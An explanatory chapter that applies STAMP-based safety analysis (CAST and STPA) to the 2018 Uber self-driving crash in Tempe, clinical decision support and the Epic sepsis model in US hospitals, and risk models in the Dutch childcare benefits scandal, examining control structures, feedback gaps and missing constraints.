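| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
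| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency |
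| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed a little before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving software had reported no sensor failure.

The software used the labels to predict how objects would move. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time her label changed, the software treated her as an object that had just appeared. The software also had no category for a pedestrian trying to cross away from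 a crosswalk.

Once the software predicted a collision, it treated the situation as an emergency if avoiding the collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that, it braked hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began slowing the car gently.

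Together, these rules make little sense. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and the car would get closer during the one-second pause. The software could therefore brake hard after the pause only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because the person had stepped back.

The one-second pause probably didn't decide the outcome. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². If the software had started braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. To stop short of her from 44 mph within its limits, the car needed about 41 metres, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. (This calculation ignores any lag in the brakes.) At that point the software had labelled her a bicycle moving along the next lane, and because of that prediction, too little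 distance was left to stop by the time the braking rules applied.

### Step 2: the control structure

The investigator next draws the hierarchy as it was on the night of the accident, including channels that existed only on paper. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, and the state of Arizona are at the top.

| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback it received |
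|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Companies' testing, through voluntary guidance | Self-assessments from companies that chose to send them |
| Arizona | Testing on its roads, through the governor's orders | No application or safety plan for cars with a person inside |
| Uber managers | Staffing, operators' rules, approval of the test programme | Crash records; video of operators, which supervisors rarely watched |
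| Uber engineers | The driving software and its connection to the car | Test data and notes from operators |
| Operator | The car, in an emergency | Her view of the road; no alert when the software held back the brakes |
| Driving software | Steering, throttle and brakes | Cameras, radar, lidar |

An investigator could also include the city of Tempe in the analysis, because it influences where people walk. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs against crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

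### Step 3: each controller in turn

For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The last question is the hardest, and it distinguishes CAST from a list of mistakes. If the investigator can't answer it, the same conditions will probably lead the next person to do the same thing.

The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up with about 1 second left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react in time.

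The operator's decision to watch television was unreasonable, and company rules forbade phone use, but her experience with the car helps explain it. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without anything happening. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that almost always works, shows that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, so improving the software made its human backup less reliable.

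The engineers held back emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms, and they had some reason to be. Over the previous year and a half, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't link those collisions to the braking rule, but they may well have made needless hard braking look like the more pressing danger.

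The engineers had also set the Volvo's own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, to turn off whenever their software was driving. Its radar used the same frequencies as theirs, and the brakes were not able to prioritize between commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber addressed both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out the priorities with Volvo. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and their results exceed the speed reduction of 28 to 30 mph that the NTSB says the system can achieve. A British research centre's track test partly supports the results, since a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

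Uber's managers had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note what the software did. In autumn 2017, they gave the operator a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and removed the second person so they could run more cars. The operator could now take the notes alone, but the second person could also notice hazards, and their presence would have made it awkward for the operator to watch television. Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, kept two people in its cars, according to Fortune (2019).

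Uber's managers had cameras pointed at the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018, checks of the video caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually looked at the video only after someone reported a possible violation, and they kept a record only if they found a violation, so the managers couldn't tell whether the problem was limited to a few operators or common. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager.

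Arizona's governor had allowed testing in 2015 on the condition that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. An order of 1 March 2018 required companies to send the state a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. It did not require a statement for cars with an operator, presumably because the state saw the operator as the safeguard. NHTSA did not want to hold back a new technology with premature rules, so it described 12 areas of safety and invited companies to report on them. By tradition, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division that does not fit a test car in which software drives and a person supervises.

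### A controller with no rule to read

The driving software belongs in step 3 too, but the question of why its action seemed reasonable has to change. For ordinary software, the investigator reads the rule and asks why someone wrote it. This worked for the freeze rule at the reactor. In Uber's car, machine-learned components detected and classified objects and helped predict their movement, as described by Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*

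A learned classifier turns sensor readings into a label through a long calculation. Training adjusts the numbers in that calculation until the labels match a large set of examples. The process model is therefore an inference from sensor data, and no line in the program defines a person with a bicycle. An investigator can establish that a label was wrong and vary the scene to see when it changes, but can't find a faulty line and correct it. Retraining may fix this case and make another worse. Because there is no written rule, the designers also can't check one against the safety constraint before the car goes on the road. They have only test results, which cover the situations somebody thought to include.

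The constraint therefore has to come from outside the classifier, and Uber's car had the information needed for one. Its label for Herzberg changed at least half a dozen times in four and a half seconds, which was good evidence that the process model was unreliable, whichever label was right. According to *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), the car had no robust strategy for resolving this uncertainty, and slowing down would probably have been safe because no other cars were on the road. An engineer could write a rule that makes the car slow down when the label of an object near its path keeps changing, until the label settles. Such a rule would also make the car slow down for shadows and plastic bags, so the engineers would have to decide how much unnecessary slowing to accept.

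The rules that discarded earlier positions, treated unknown objects as stationary and held back the brakes were design decisions that someone could have read and questioned, so the opacity of machine learning is not enough to explain the accident. An analyst who asked "what happens if the label is wrong?" would have had a good chance of finding these rules without understanding the classifier. Engineers have since adapted STPA to ask such questions systematically about learned components.

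Uber changed all of these rules after the crash. It reported that in a simulation the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so the result shows that they fixed this case but gives little evidence of how the software would handle others.

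### Step 4: flaws that cross the structure

The most important flaw appears only when the investigator compares the controllers, because nearly all of them assumed that the operator would step in. The software left emergencies to her. The engineers relied on her when they turned off the factory automatic braking. The managers removed her colleague from the car and seldom watched the video. Arizona required very little as long as someone was in the car. Each decision removed some protection and was justified by her presence, but nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. This closely matches Rasmussen's account of defence in depth.

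Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Uber's trainers taught operators to expect jaywalkers and used motorised dummies for practice, and operators met jaywalkers on the road. But that knowledge didn't become a requirement for the software, which had no category for jaywalkers.

### Step 5: recommendations

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It also asked Uber to complete a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that the measures against them work. Uber had already put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds, and created a safety department separate from the developers.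 It resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

An analyst using CAST would also recommend that before anyone at the company removes a safeguard, they must find out which other decisions rely on it. That rule would have applied to the factory brakes and the second operator, and it would have required the two groups to talk to each other. The analyst would also identify who will check later that each recommendation is working. For the new camera, a supervisor receives a report every time the chime sounds, which is a good check as long as the supervisor keeps reading the reports.

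The NTSB's statement of probable cause put the operator's failure to monitor the road first, and listed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and Arizona's oversight as contributing factors. A CAST report would use nearly all the same facts but would not rank them this way. The ranking matters because a reader who stops at the operator's failure will conclude that Uber hired the wrong person.

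### Other analyses of the crash

Neville Stanton, a British human factors specialist, applied CAST and seven other methods to the crash for the RAC Foundation, a motoring charity. He published this work in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) eight months before the NTSB's final report, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for new facts about the causes. In an academic paper with the same title, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues found that only two of the eight methods, CAST and AcciMap, covered every level from equipment to government. AcciMap is Rasmussen's method of charting decisions and events at each level with lines between them.

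Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for road accidents. It scored best on their theoretical test, matching six of seven principles about how accidents happen, but both AcciMap and the principles come from Rasmussen, and they acknowledge that the result is hardly surprising. They also scored the practical criteria themselves. More usefully, they warn that AcciMap has no built-in list of contributing factors, so different analysts may chart the same accident differently. With CAST, investigators at least answer the same questions, though two of them could still disagree about where the diagram should end.

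### When the regulator's feedback is wrong

Cruise had its own serious accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated cars, analysed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). A human driver hit a pedestrian and drove off, and an automated Cruise taxi then struck her as well. The taxi then dragged her underneath it while trying to reach a safer stopping place. Several sensors had detected her, but the software did not recognise the situation, and it started the manoeuvre almost at once, before Cruise's remote staff could assess what had happened.

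Moving to a safer place is sensible after most collisions. The new problem at Cruise was that the company did not volunteer afterwards that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A regulator who knows only about the first impact will ask whether the car could have braked sooner, and has no reason to examine the manoeuvre that followed. Arizona had asked for almost no information before the Tempe accident, while after the San Francisco accident the authorities received information with an essential part missing. The second situation may be worse, because a regulator who has received a report has less reason to look for more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that discusses the two accidents together, also counts Cruise's disclosure among the failures.

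Accurate feedback can still measure the wrong thing. California requires developers to hold testing permits and to report each year how often the operator or the software ended automated driving. The NTSB relays the criticism that a developer could lower this count by making the software stay in control longer in doubtful situations.

In 2019 NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving. Sixteen companies had sent it self-assessments, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, so NHTSA gets feedback only after a crash. The order does not meet the NTSB's request for compulsory safety plans that NHTSA would evaluate, with safeguards against inattentive operators. As of 2025, federal rules still did not require NHTSA to approve a safety plan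 before a company tested an otherwise ordinary car on public roads.

### Whether "inadequate control" explains anything

Critics can argue that analyses like this one are circular, because any accident implies that some control was inadequate. "Inadequate control" would then describe Tempe, Bhopal and a fall on the stairs at home equally well.

No accident could refute STAMP's general thesis, so the Tempe crash can't confirm it. But the explanation of the crash rests on particular claims about who had which information and what they did with it, and those claims can be wrong. The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the company's tablet, but its records showed that she hadn't touched it since about 19 minutes before the crash. If the records had matched her account, the investigation would have had to treat the tablet's design as a cause. The NTSB also considered fatigue,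 driving experience and mechanical defects and ruled them out. The control account also implies that a different operator might well have done the same thing. The 18 earlier violations support this, but nobody can say how strongly without knowing how many hours of video supervisors watched.

### Whether hindsight draws the diagram

An investigator who knows the outcome will add a box to the control diagram wherever something went wrong and label it a missing control. By the evening before the crash, the same control structure had been in place for tens of thousands of trips along that route without a death.

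One test for this is to keep only the findings that evidence from before 18 March 2018 could have supported. Most of the findings about people pass. Uber had caught operators using phones and had covered jaywalkers in their training. It had earlier put two people in each car, and a competitor still did. In 2015, SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, had published guidance on training and supervising test operators. Psychologists had been documenting complacency since at least the early 1990s.

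The findings about software are less convincing. The rule that discarded earlier positions looks absurd next to the table of labels, but nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that anyone had noticed its effect before the crash, though someone could have. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He is right about the inattentive operator. The problem with the changing labels could fairly be called avoidable, but "predictable" is a little too strong. Nobody has counted the similar test programmes that killed no one, so the analysis can't show how likely the accident was.

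### Whether everybody's fault is nobody's

Prosecutors in Yavapai County announced that they would bring no criminal charges against Uber, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Uber settled with the family without admitting liability, according to Ryan et al. The operator did face charges, a contrast that Green emphasises in *Death By Uber 1*. Responsibility therefore narrowed to the controller with the least power over the system's design, although CAST played no part in this.

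In a CAST analysis, each party's responsibility is separate, so other people's failures don't reduce the safety driver's. She had a task and knew the rule, and an attentive person could probably have prevented the death. The head of operations was responsible for managing safety but lacked the background for it, supervisors had the video but rarely watched it, and Arizona had the authority to demand a plan but didn't.

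The objection does apply to one popular kind of finding. The NTSB attributes Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". No particular person is responsible for fixing a company's culture, so the company can accept the criticism and carry on as before. A specific requirement, such as "The head of operations must review a random sample of operator video every week and report the violation rate", makes it clear who is responsible if the work isn't done.

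## Clinical decision support in US veterans' hospitals

Hospitals use clinical decision support software to help doctors and nurses choose tests and treatments. The software reads a patient's electronic record and displays alerts, reminders and recommendations, such as a warning that a new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. Much of it follows rules that people wrote by hand. Unlike the software in Uber's car, it rarely acts on anyone directly. It contributes to harm when a clinician follows bad advice, or doesn't get a warning that should have appeared.

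The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, with 170 inpatient facilities and more than 1,300 outpatient ones. In 2018 it signed a contract for a new record system with Cerner, which Oracle later bought (Leveson and Powell, 2025, *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner EHR and Potential Paths Forward*). The system went live at its first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, in 2020. According to The Spokesman-Review, VA has disclosed that the system played a role in more than 4,400 cases of harm, including six deaths. Those cases cover the whole record system, so they don't show how much harm the alerts caused.

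In September 2025, Thomas, Kim and colleagues at MIT published *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, an STPA of the decision support part of that system. They looked for weaknesses in the software and in the way VA manages it.

### How the team carried out the study

The team interviewed an unstated number of experts and analysed the parts of the system it could cover within the contract period. It listed six losses, ranging from a patient's death to staff burnout and unaffordable care. The main hazard is that a patient receives less than an acceptable standard of care. That wording is close to the circular definitions that Leveson and Thomas warn against, so nearly all the detail has to come from the unsafe control actions.

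In this control structure, a clinician who wants a new alert asks the clinical council for their specialty, a group of clinicians that meets regularly. If the council agrees, it sends the request to VA's health IT team, which decides whether the rule is feasible, writes it and puts it into use. The software then applies the rule to patients' records and can either show an alert or block an order. About a third of all rules are ready-made "model rules" from Oracle.

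Feedback on how a rule is working can come through three channels. Clinicians can submit a ticket, the software records how often each rule fires and how often clinicians override it, and VA investigates adverse events. Most of the study's findings concern feedback that was lost in one of these channels.

### A broken rule and a missing comparison

One of the 13 unsafe control actions that the team examined in detail is the health IT team's failure to fix a broken rule. Kim (2025) had already worked through an example in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*. In it, a rule reminds doctors to order a laboratory test for patients who have taken a certain drug for some time. The record system's internal code for the drug changes, but nobody updates the rule, so it keeps checking for the old code and never fires. The IT team may take the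 silence as a sign that the rule is working. A doctor who has never seen the reminder has no reason to report that it is missing.

In *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, a talk by Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2026), a VA interviewee says of broken rules, "if nobody submits a ticket, we just don't know that." The team can check a rule with an audit report, but the report goes back only one month, so if the rule broke two months ago, the evidence is gone. The talk recommends monitoring changes such as new drug codes and updated guidelines, and linking each rule to the codes and guidelines it depends on, so that someone can find the affected rules before a patient misses a test.

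In the second example, a doctor orders two drugs at the same time that are dangerous in combination. The software compares each new drug with the medications already active in the patient's chart but doesn't compare the two new drugs with each other, so no alert appears. As at the chemical reactor, every part does what its designers intended. A pharmacist may notice the problem, unless the patient collects the drugs from different pharmacies. The team presents this as a scenario and doesn't report that it hurt anyone. A tester who entered one drug at a time would never find this problem, which is a good reason to perform a hazard analysis before such software goes into use, as the team recommends.

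### Seven weaknesses behind the scenarios

Thomas and colleagues trace their scenarios to seven "systemic factors", beginning with feedback that VA collects but doesn't use. The software fired 10 million alerts in 30 days, and clinicians overrode 85.1 percent of alerts across all agencies and rules. The override rate was 92 percent in a second count, but that count included purely informational alerts, where clicking the only button, "OK", counts as an override. Nobody at VA has the job of calculating the rate for alerts that call for a decision. Other feedback arrives late or is hard to find. Oracle doesn't reliably announce new versions of its model rules, and VA is several versions behind on some of them. When VA approves a rule, it carefully records the reason for it, but doesn't link that record to the rule in use.

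In their 2026 talk, Thomas and colleagues present 85 to 92 percent as the rate of "nuisance alerts", meaning alerts that are false or need no action. The data can't support that, because a tired clinician may override a correct alert, which is why alert fatigue is dangerous. Thomas and colleagues also say that nuisance rates above roughly 10 to 30 percent are often worse than having no alerts. If both claims were right, VA should consider turning the alerts off, which the team does not recommend.

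The next factor is VA's reactive monitoring, which depends on clinicians to report faults they meet during patient care. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software, in which 93 percent had experienced at least one malfunction of decision support in the past year. The figures for how malfunctions were found were 83 percent for user reports, 48 percent for the officers' own use, 31 percent for testing and 21 percent for performance reports. The team treats the 83 percent as the share of defects found in live care, but the figures add up to 183 percent, so they more likely count officers than defects. The survey still indicates that officers heard about faults from users more often than from tests.

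VA has only three or four people to manage about 4,000 rules. With four people working 1,800 hours a year each, every rule would get less than two hours of attention annually, even if nobody wrote a new rule or answered a ticket. The servers are also under strain, and when they are overloaded, the software may skip a check without notifying anyone.

As examples of inadequate oversight, the team reports that neither Oracle nor VA performs an effective hazard analysis of the software, and that no government rule seems to require one. It argues that fixing a fault in operation can cost over 1,500 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage, but that figure is the top of a range that starts at 29 times, so it is a poor guide to what VA would save.

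A rule that is useful in one department can be dangerous in another when their priorities compete. One rule updates the weight used to calculate drug doses whenever someone records a new measurement. Ward staff value it because doctors often forget to enter this weight and VA nurses are not allowed to. Cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. If a patient is weighed at a routine appointment, the rule changes the weight, and the specialists have to review the treatment plan by hand. Nobody in the control structure is responsible for deciding between these legitimate needs.

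The sixth factor, which came up repeatedly in interviews, is that clinical rules have no owner responsible for checking whether they still match medical guidelines or have had unintended effects. Many groups at VA assume that the health IT team does this, but the team regards it as outside its role. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced "super users" voluntarily look after their own rules, but this help ends when they change jobs.

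Finally, VA learns too little from past adverse events. Its investigators analyse their causes but do not regularly report to the health IT team, even when a decision support rule was responsible. Nobody interviewed could remember an investigation that had identified a fault in decision support.

These factors overlap, and two of them, ownership and staffing, explain much of the rest. If each rule had an owner, someone would have a reason to read the override data, follow guidelines and ask investigators what they had found. But the same four people would not have time to do this for 4,000 rules, so staffing has to change along with ownership.

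### How far the evidence goes

Leveson and Thomas wrote the STPA handbook, so the method's own developers carried out this demonstration. VA experts reviewed the findings only to confirm that they were plausible. The team did not compare its results with another method's, and it describes its lists of unsafe control actions and scenarios as incomplete.

Many of the scenarios also came from the interviews. The staff already knew that rules had no owners and that the logs disappeared after a month, so a good interviewer without a control diagram might have learned the same things. STPA gave the team a reason to ask about every way information could return, and it helped them connect the answers. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about how VA manages its rules, but much weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods.

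The team measured no patient outcomes, so it can't say how many patients broken rules have harmed or how many its recommendations would protect. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had made 18 recommendations of its own about the new record system, and as of December 2025 VA had not fully implemented 16 of them. Those concerned matters such as costs, schedule and testing, but VA's record on them is a reason to think it may not act quickly on the team's recommendations either.

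### What a repaired structure would contain

A companion report, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), describes how VA could organise the work. It defines a safety management system as the allocation of responsibility, authority and accountability for safety within an organisation. It proposes putting one person in charge of patient safety across VA's health system. That person would report directly to the Deputy Undersecretary for Health, who makes decisions for the whole organisation.

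Leveson and colleagues divide the duties into four "pillars": setting policy and culture, controlling hazards, managing daily operations, and learning from experience. All four draw on a safety information system, which stores known hazards, what people did about them, and the reasons for past decisions. They rank this system second only to management's commitment in reducing losses, but they cite a 1982 study of six companies, which is thin support for such a general claim. Storing the reason for a rule where the next person can find it is worthwhile whether or not the ranking holds.

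With this system in place, the broken laboratory rule would have been handled differently. Anyone changing the drug code would first have to check which rules used it. The reminder's owner would then update it, with the original reason for the rule at hand. If the check missed the rule, a monthly report could show that a reminder that used to fire every day had stopped. Doctors would see "Accept" and "Reject" buttons instead of a single "OK", so the owner could tell how many of them found the reminder useful. Anyone who submitted a ticket would hear what happened to it, because people stop reporting problems when nobody replies.

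Leveson and colleagues reject pushing safety decisions down to the lowest levels, because people there can't see the rest of the organisation. That is in tension with Leveson's usual remedy for delay, which is to delegate. The dosing-weight rule supports deciding at a higher level, since staff on the wards and in the cancer clinic each see half of the problem. But sending every outdated drug code to a central office would be slow and pointless. Owners could sensibly correct their own rules and refer conflicts between departments to a higher level.

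According to the report, a hospital can buy software from a vendor but can't hand over responsibility for safety, because the vendor also has to make a profit. VA would have to agree with Oracle on how it learns about new model rules, and then check that the messages arrive.

### The Epic sepsis model

People can at least read a rule about drug interactions, but some decision support relies on models learned from data. The best-known of these models predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studies associate each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

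Epic, a competitor of Oracle, built a sepsis model into its record system. The first version was a regression, a formula that combines facts about the patient into a risk score, and its weights were fixed. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients whose data weren't used to build the model. In the test, the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases.

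Results elsewhere varied widely. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version across external validations, so it performed slightly worse than chance in at least one of them.

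Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and Epic's customers train it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, so the 2021 result no longer fairly describes the product. But performance still differed considerably between institutions, alerts were frequent, and most alerted patients did not have sepsis. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients and to silence some alerts.

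### Who should have noticed the missed cases

VA's new record system comes from Oracle, so the sepsis model is not part of the MIT study. Kim's version of the control structure is general enough to fit it, however, and she names Epic as one of the vendors. Applied to the first version of the model, it looks roughly like this:

| Controller | What it could learn about missed cases | What it could do |
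|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | A patient has sepsis and no alert appeared, one case at a time | Report the case |
| Clinical council | The hospital's miss rate, if someone calculates it | Ask for a new alert threshold, or for withdrawal |
| Health IT team | Scores, alerts and later diagnoses for every patient | Change the threshold or switch the alerts off |
| Epic | Results from hospitals that share them | Change the weights or replace the model |
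| Federal regulators | What vendors disclose | Set conditions for certifying record systems |

The hospital should have been the first to notice the problem, because it held both the model's scores and the patients' eventual diagnoses, and it decided whether clinicians saw the alerts. But according to the multicentre validation, health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The hospital has the same gap as VA if neither the clinical council, which has the medical authority, nor the IT team, which has the data, is responsible for comparing alerts with diagnoses.

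Clinicians were unlikely to report missing alerts. A doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert treats the patient and has little reason to submit a ticket, while a doctor who doesn't recognise it can't know that there is a missing alert to report.

Override rates wouldn't show how many cases a model misses either, because a missed case generates no alert to override. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of a hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis. One model alerts on 200 of them and on 600 patients without sepsis. A better model alerts on 480 of them and on 1,440 patients without sepsis. In both cases 75 percent of the alerts are false, so clinicians who override exactly the false ones produce the same override rate. Yet the first model misses 400 patients with sepsis, while the second misses 120.

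The hospital needs to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, and check whether and when the model flagged each one. It first has to choose among several definitions of sepsis. Timing matters because researchers often evaluate the model by patient, for example by taking the highest score each patient received. If that score came after doctors had started antibiotics, it counts as a success even though it didn't help the patient. Good alerts can also look false afterwards, because early treatment may prevent the organ damage that would have confirmed the diagnosis.

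A hospital that found a high miss rate could lower the threshold, which would produce more alerts, including more false ones, or it could withdraw the model. Only Epic could change the first version's fixed weights. Regulators had little part in this. Leveson and colleagues write that federal certification of record systems concentrates on security, privacy, usability and data exchange, and that most health software outside medical devices needs no safety certification. A 2024 federal rule did require vendors of certified record systems to give hospitals information on how their predictive models were developed and tested. This information helps a hospital choose a model, but the hospital can't learn from it how many of its own patients the model misses.

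Training the second version locally gives each hospital more of the responsibility. Each hospital's model may behave differently, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence for another. Patients, laboratory tests and treatment habits also change over time, so someone has to decide when to retrain the model and whether the new one is better. Whoever is responsible for the model needs the authority to switch it off and a regular count of the patients it missed.

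## Fraud detection in the Dutch childcare benefits system

People disagree more about what a benefits system should prevent than hospital staff do about whether a missed case of sepsis is a loss. Some mainly want the system to stop fraud, others mainly want it to leave honest families alone, and a rule that serves one aim can damage the other. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the law at the time allowed some of the worst of what it did to them. Applying STAMP to this case therefore means analysing a harm that is an injustice, and limits that people dispute.

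### What happened

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare. In 2020, about 583,000 households received this benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. A single office within the tax administration granted and paid the benefit, checked that parents followed the rules, and recovered money from those who hadn't.

The office used risk models to select cases for case workers to check by hand. According to a memo from the Dutch Ministry of Finance, AP found that the office had acted unlawfully by processing data on dual nationality, using nationality in risk selection, and using it to look for organised fraud. AP also judged the last two practices discriminatory, though according to the memo it found neither racial discrimination nor ethnic profiling. The tax administration should have erased the data on Dutch citizens' second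 nationality by January 2014. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, notes that a second nationality has no bearing on a claim. In November 2021 AP held the finance minister responsible and imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

The repayment demands did more financial damage. If a family had received more than it was entitled to, the office could reclaim the whole benefit, not just the excess. Enbergs recounts in his master's thesis, *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (2024), that the Council of State, the highest court of appeal in administrative law, allowed this. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology writes that more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. He also mentions forced divorces and suicides.

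According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a parliamentary commission concluded in its February 2024 report that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had created hype. The commission warned that the same thing could happen again.

### The control structure

Enbergs carried out an STPA of the tax administration's fraud process, and Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) published a short version as *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. Both centre on FSV, the database in which officials recorded signs of possible fraud. Enbergs treats law and policy as part of the system's environment. The table below has a wider scope and also treats parliament, the courts and the AP as controllers.

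| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback it received |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Benefits law; pressure on the ministry to act against fraud | Press reports about fraud; the ministry's answers |
| Ministry of Finance | The tax administration's priorities | Reports from the tax administration |
| Managers at the tax administration | Staffing, the database, the risk models | Warnings from inside, which they did not act on |
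| Risk models | Which cases went to a case worker | Until 2019, data from the office's own list of suspects |
| Case workers | Findings of error, fraud or gross negligence | Signals with no clear record of who had entered or changed them |
| Collection agency | Repayment and payment plans | Lists drawn from the database, without access to it |
| Courts | Whether a decision stood | Appeals from individual families |
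| AP | Use of personal data | The tax administration's answers, some of them false |

Families are at the bottom of this structure. They could appeal to the courts, but the collection agency had no appeal process for people it regarded as fraudsters.

Enbergs and colleagues identify three familiar safety problems. Several divisions used the database, each with its own standards for entering and updating signals, so a case worker often couldn't tell who had entered a signal or what anyone had done about it.

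The office also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and people stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. Risk models flagged any signal about a listed person and passed it to a case worker, and data from the list was used to train and test the models. As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of families make a mistake, whether or not they are on the list. Case workers check 500 of 1,000 listed families and find 50 mistakes, then check 50 of 1,000 unlisted families and find 5. A model that learns from these totals, without the number of checks, will rate listed families ten times as risky as unlisted ones.

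The collection agency misunderstood a checkbox labelled "1x1". A tick meant that a case worker should assess the person individually, but the agency thought it meant proven fraud and denied those people a personal payment plan. Each office acted on its own understanding of the form, much as the letter R meant one thing to the Cali pilots and another in their navigation computer.

### The missing constraints

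Four constraints would have prevented much of the harm:

- The office must not select families by nationality without an objective justification.
- Nobody may act on a suspicion before someone has verified it.
- A family must come off the monitoring list if the evidence doesn't support the suspicion.
- A repayment must be in proportion to the error.

Data protection law already contained the constraint on nationality, and AP was supposed to enforce it. But the benefits office gave AP incorrect information and did not correct it until April 2019, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that AP's chairman said the tax administration had put his investigators on the wrong track several times. AP therefore had wrong answers to the question it was asking, whereas the regulators in the Cruise case lacked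 one essential fact.

The process itself lacked controls on how the office handled suspicions of fraud. The office's fraud desk sent unverified signals to other government bodies, so correcting the database would not have corrected those bodies' records. The database and the models also kept no logs of decisions, which made it hard to reconstruct why someone was under suspicion.

As the Council of State applied the law, it did not include the constraint for repayments. When a family appealed, the feedback reached a judge with the power to act, but the judge could read the case carefully and still uphold a ruinous demand because it was lawful under that interpretation.

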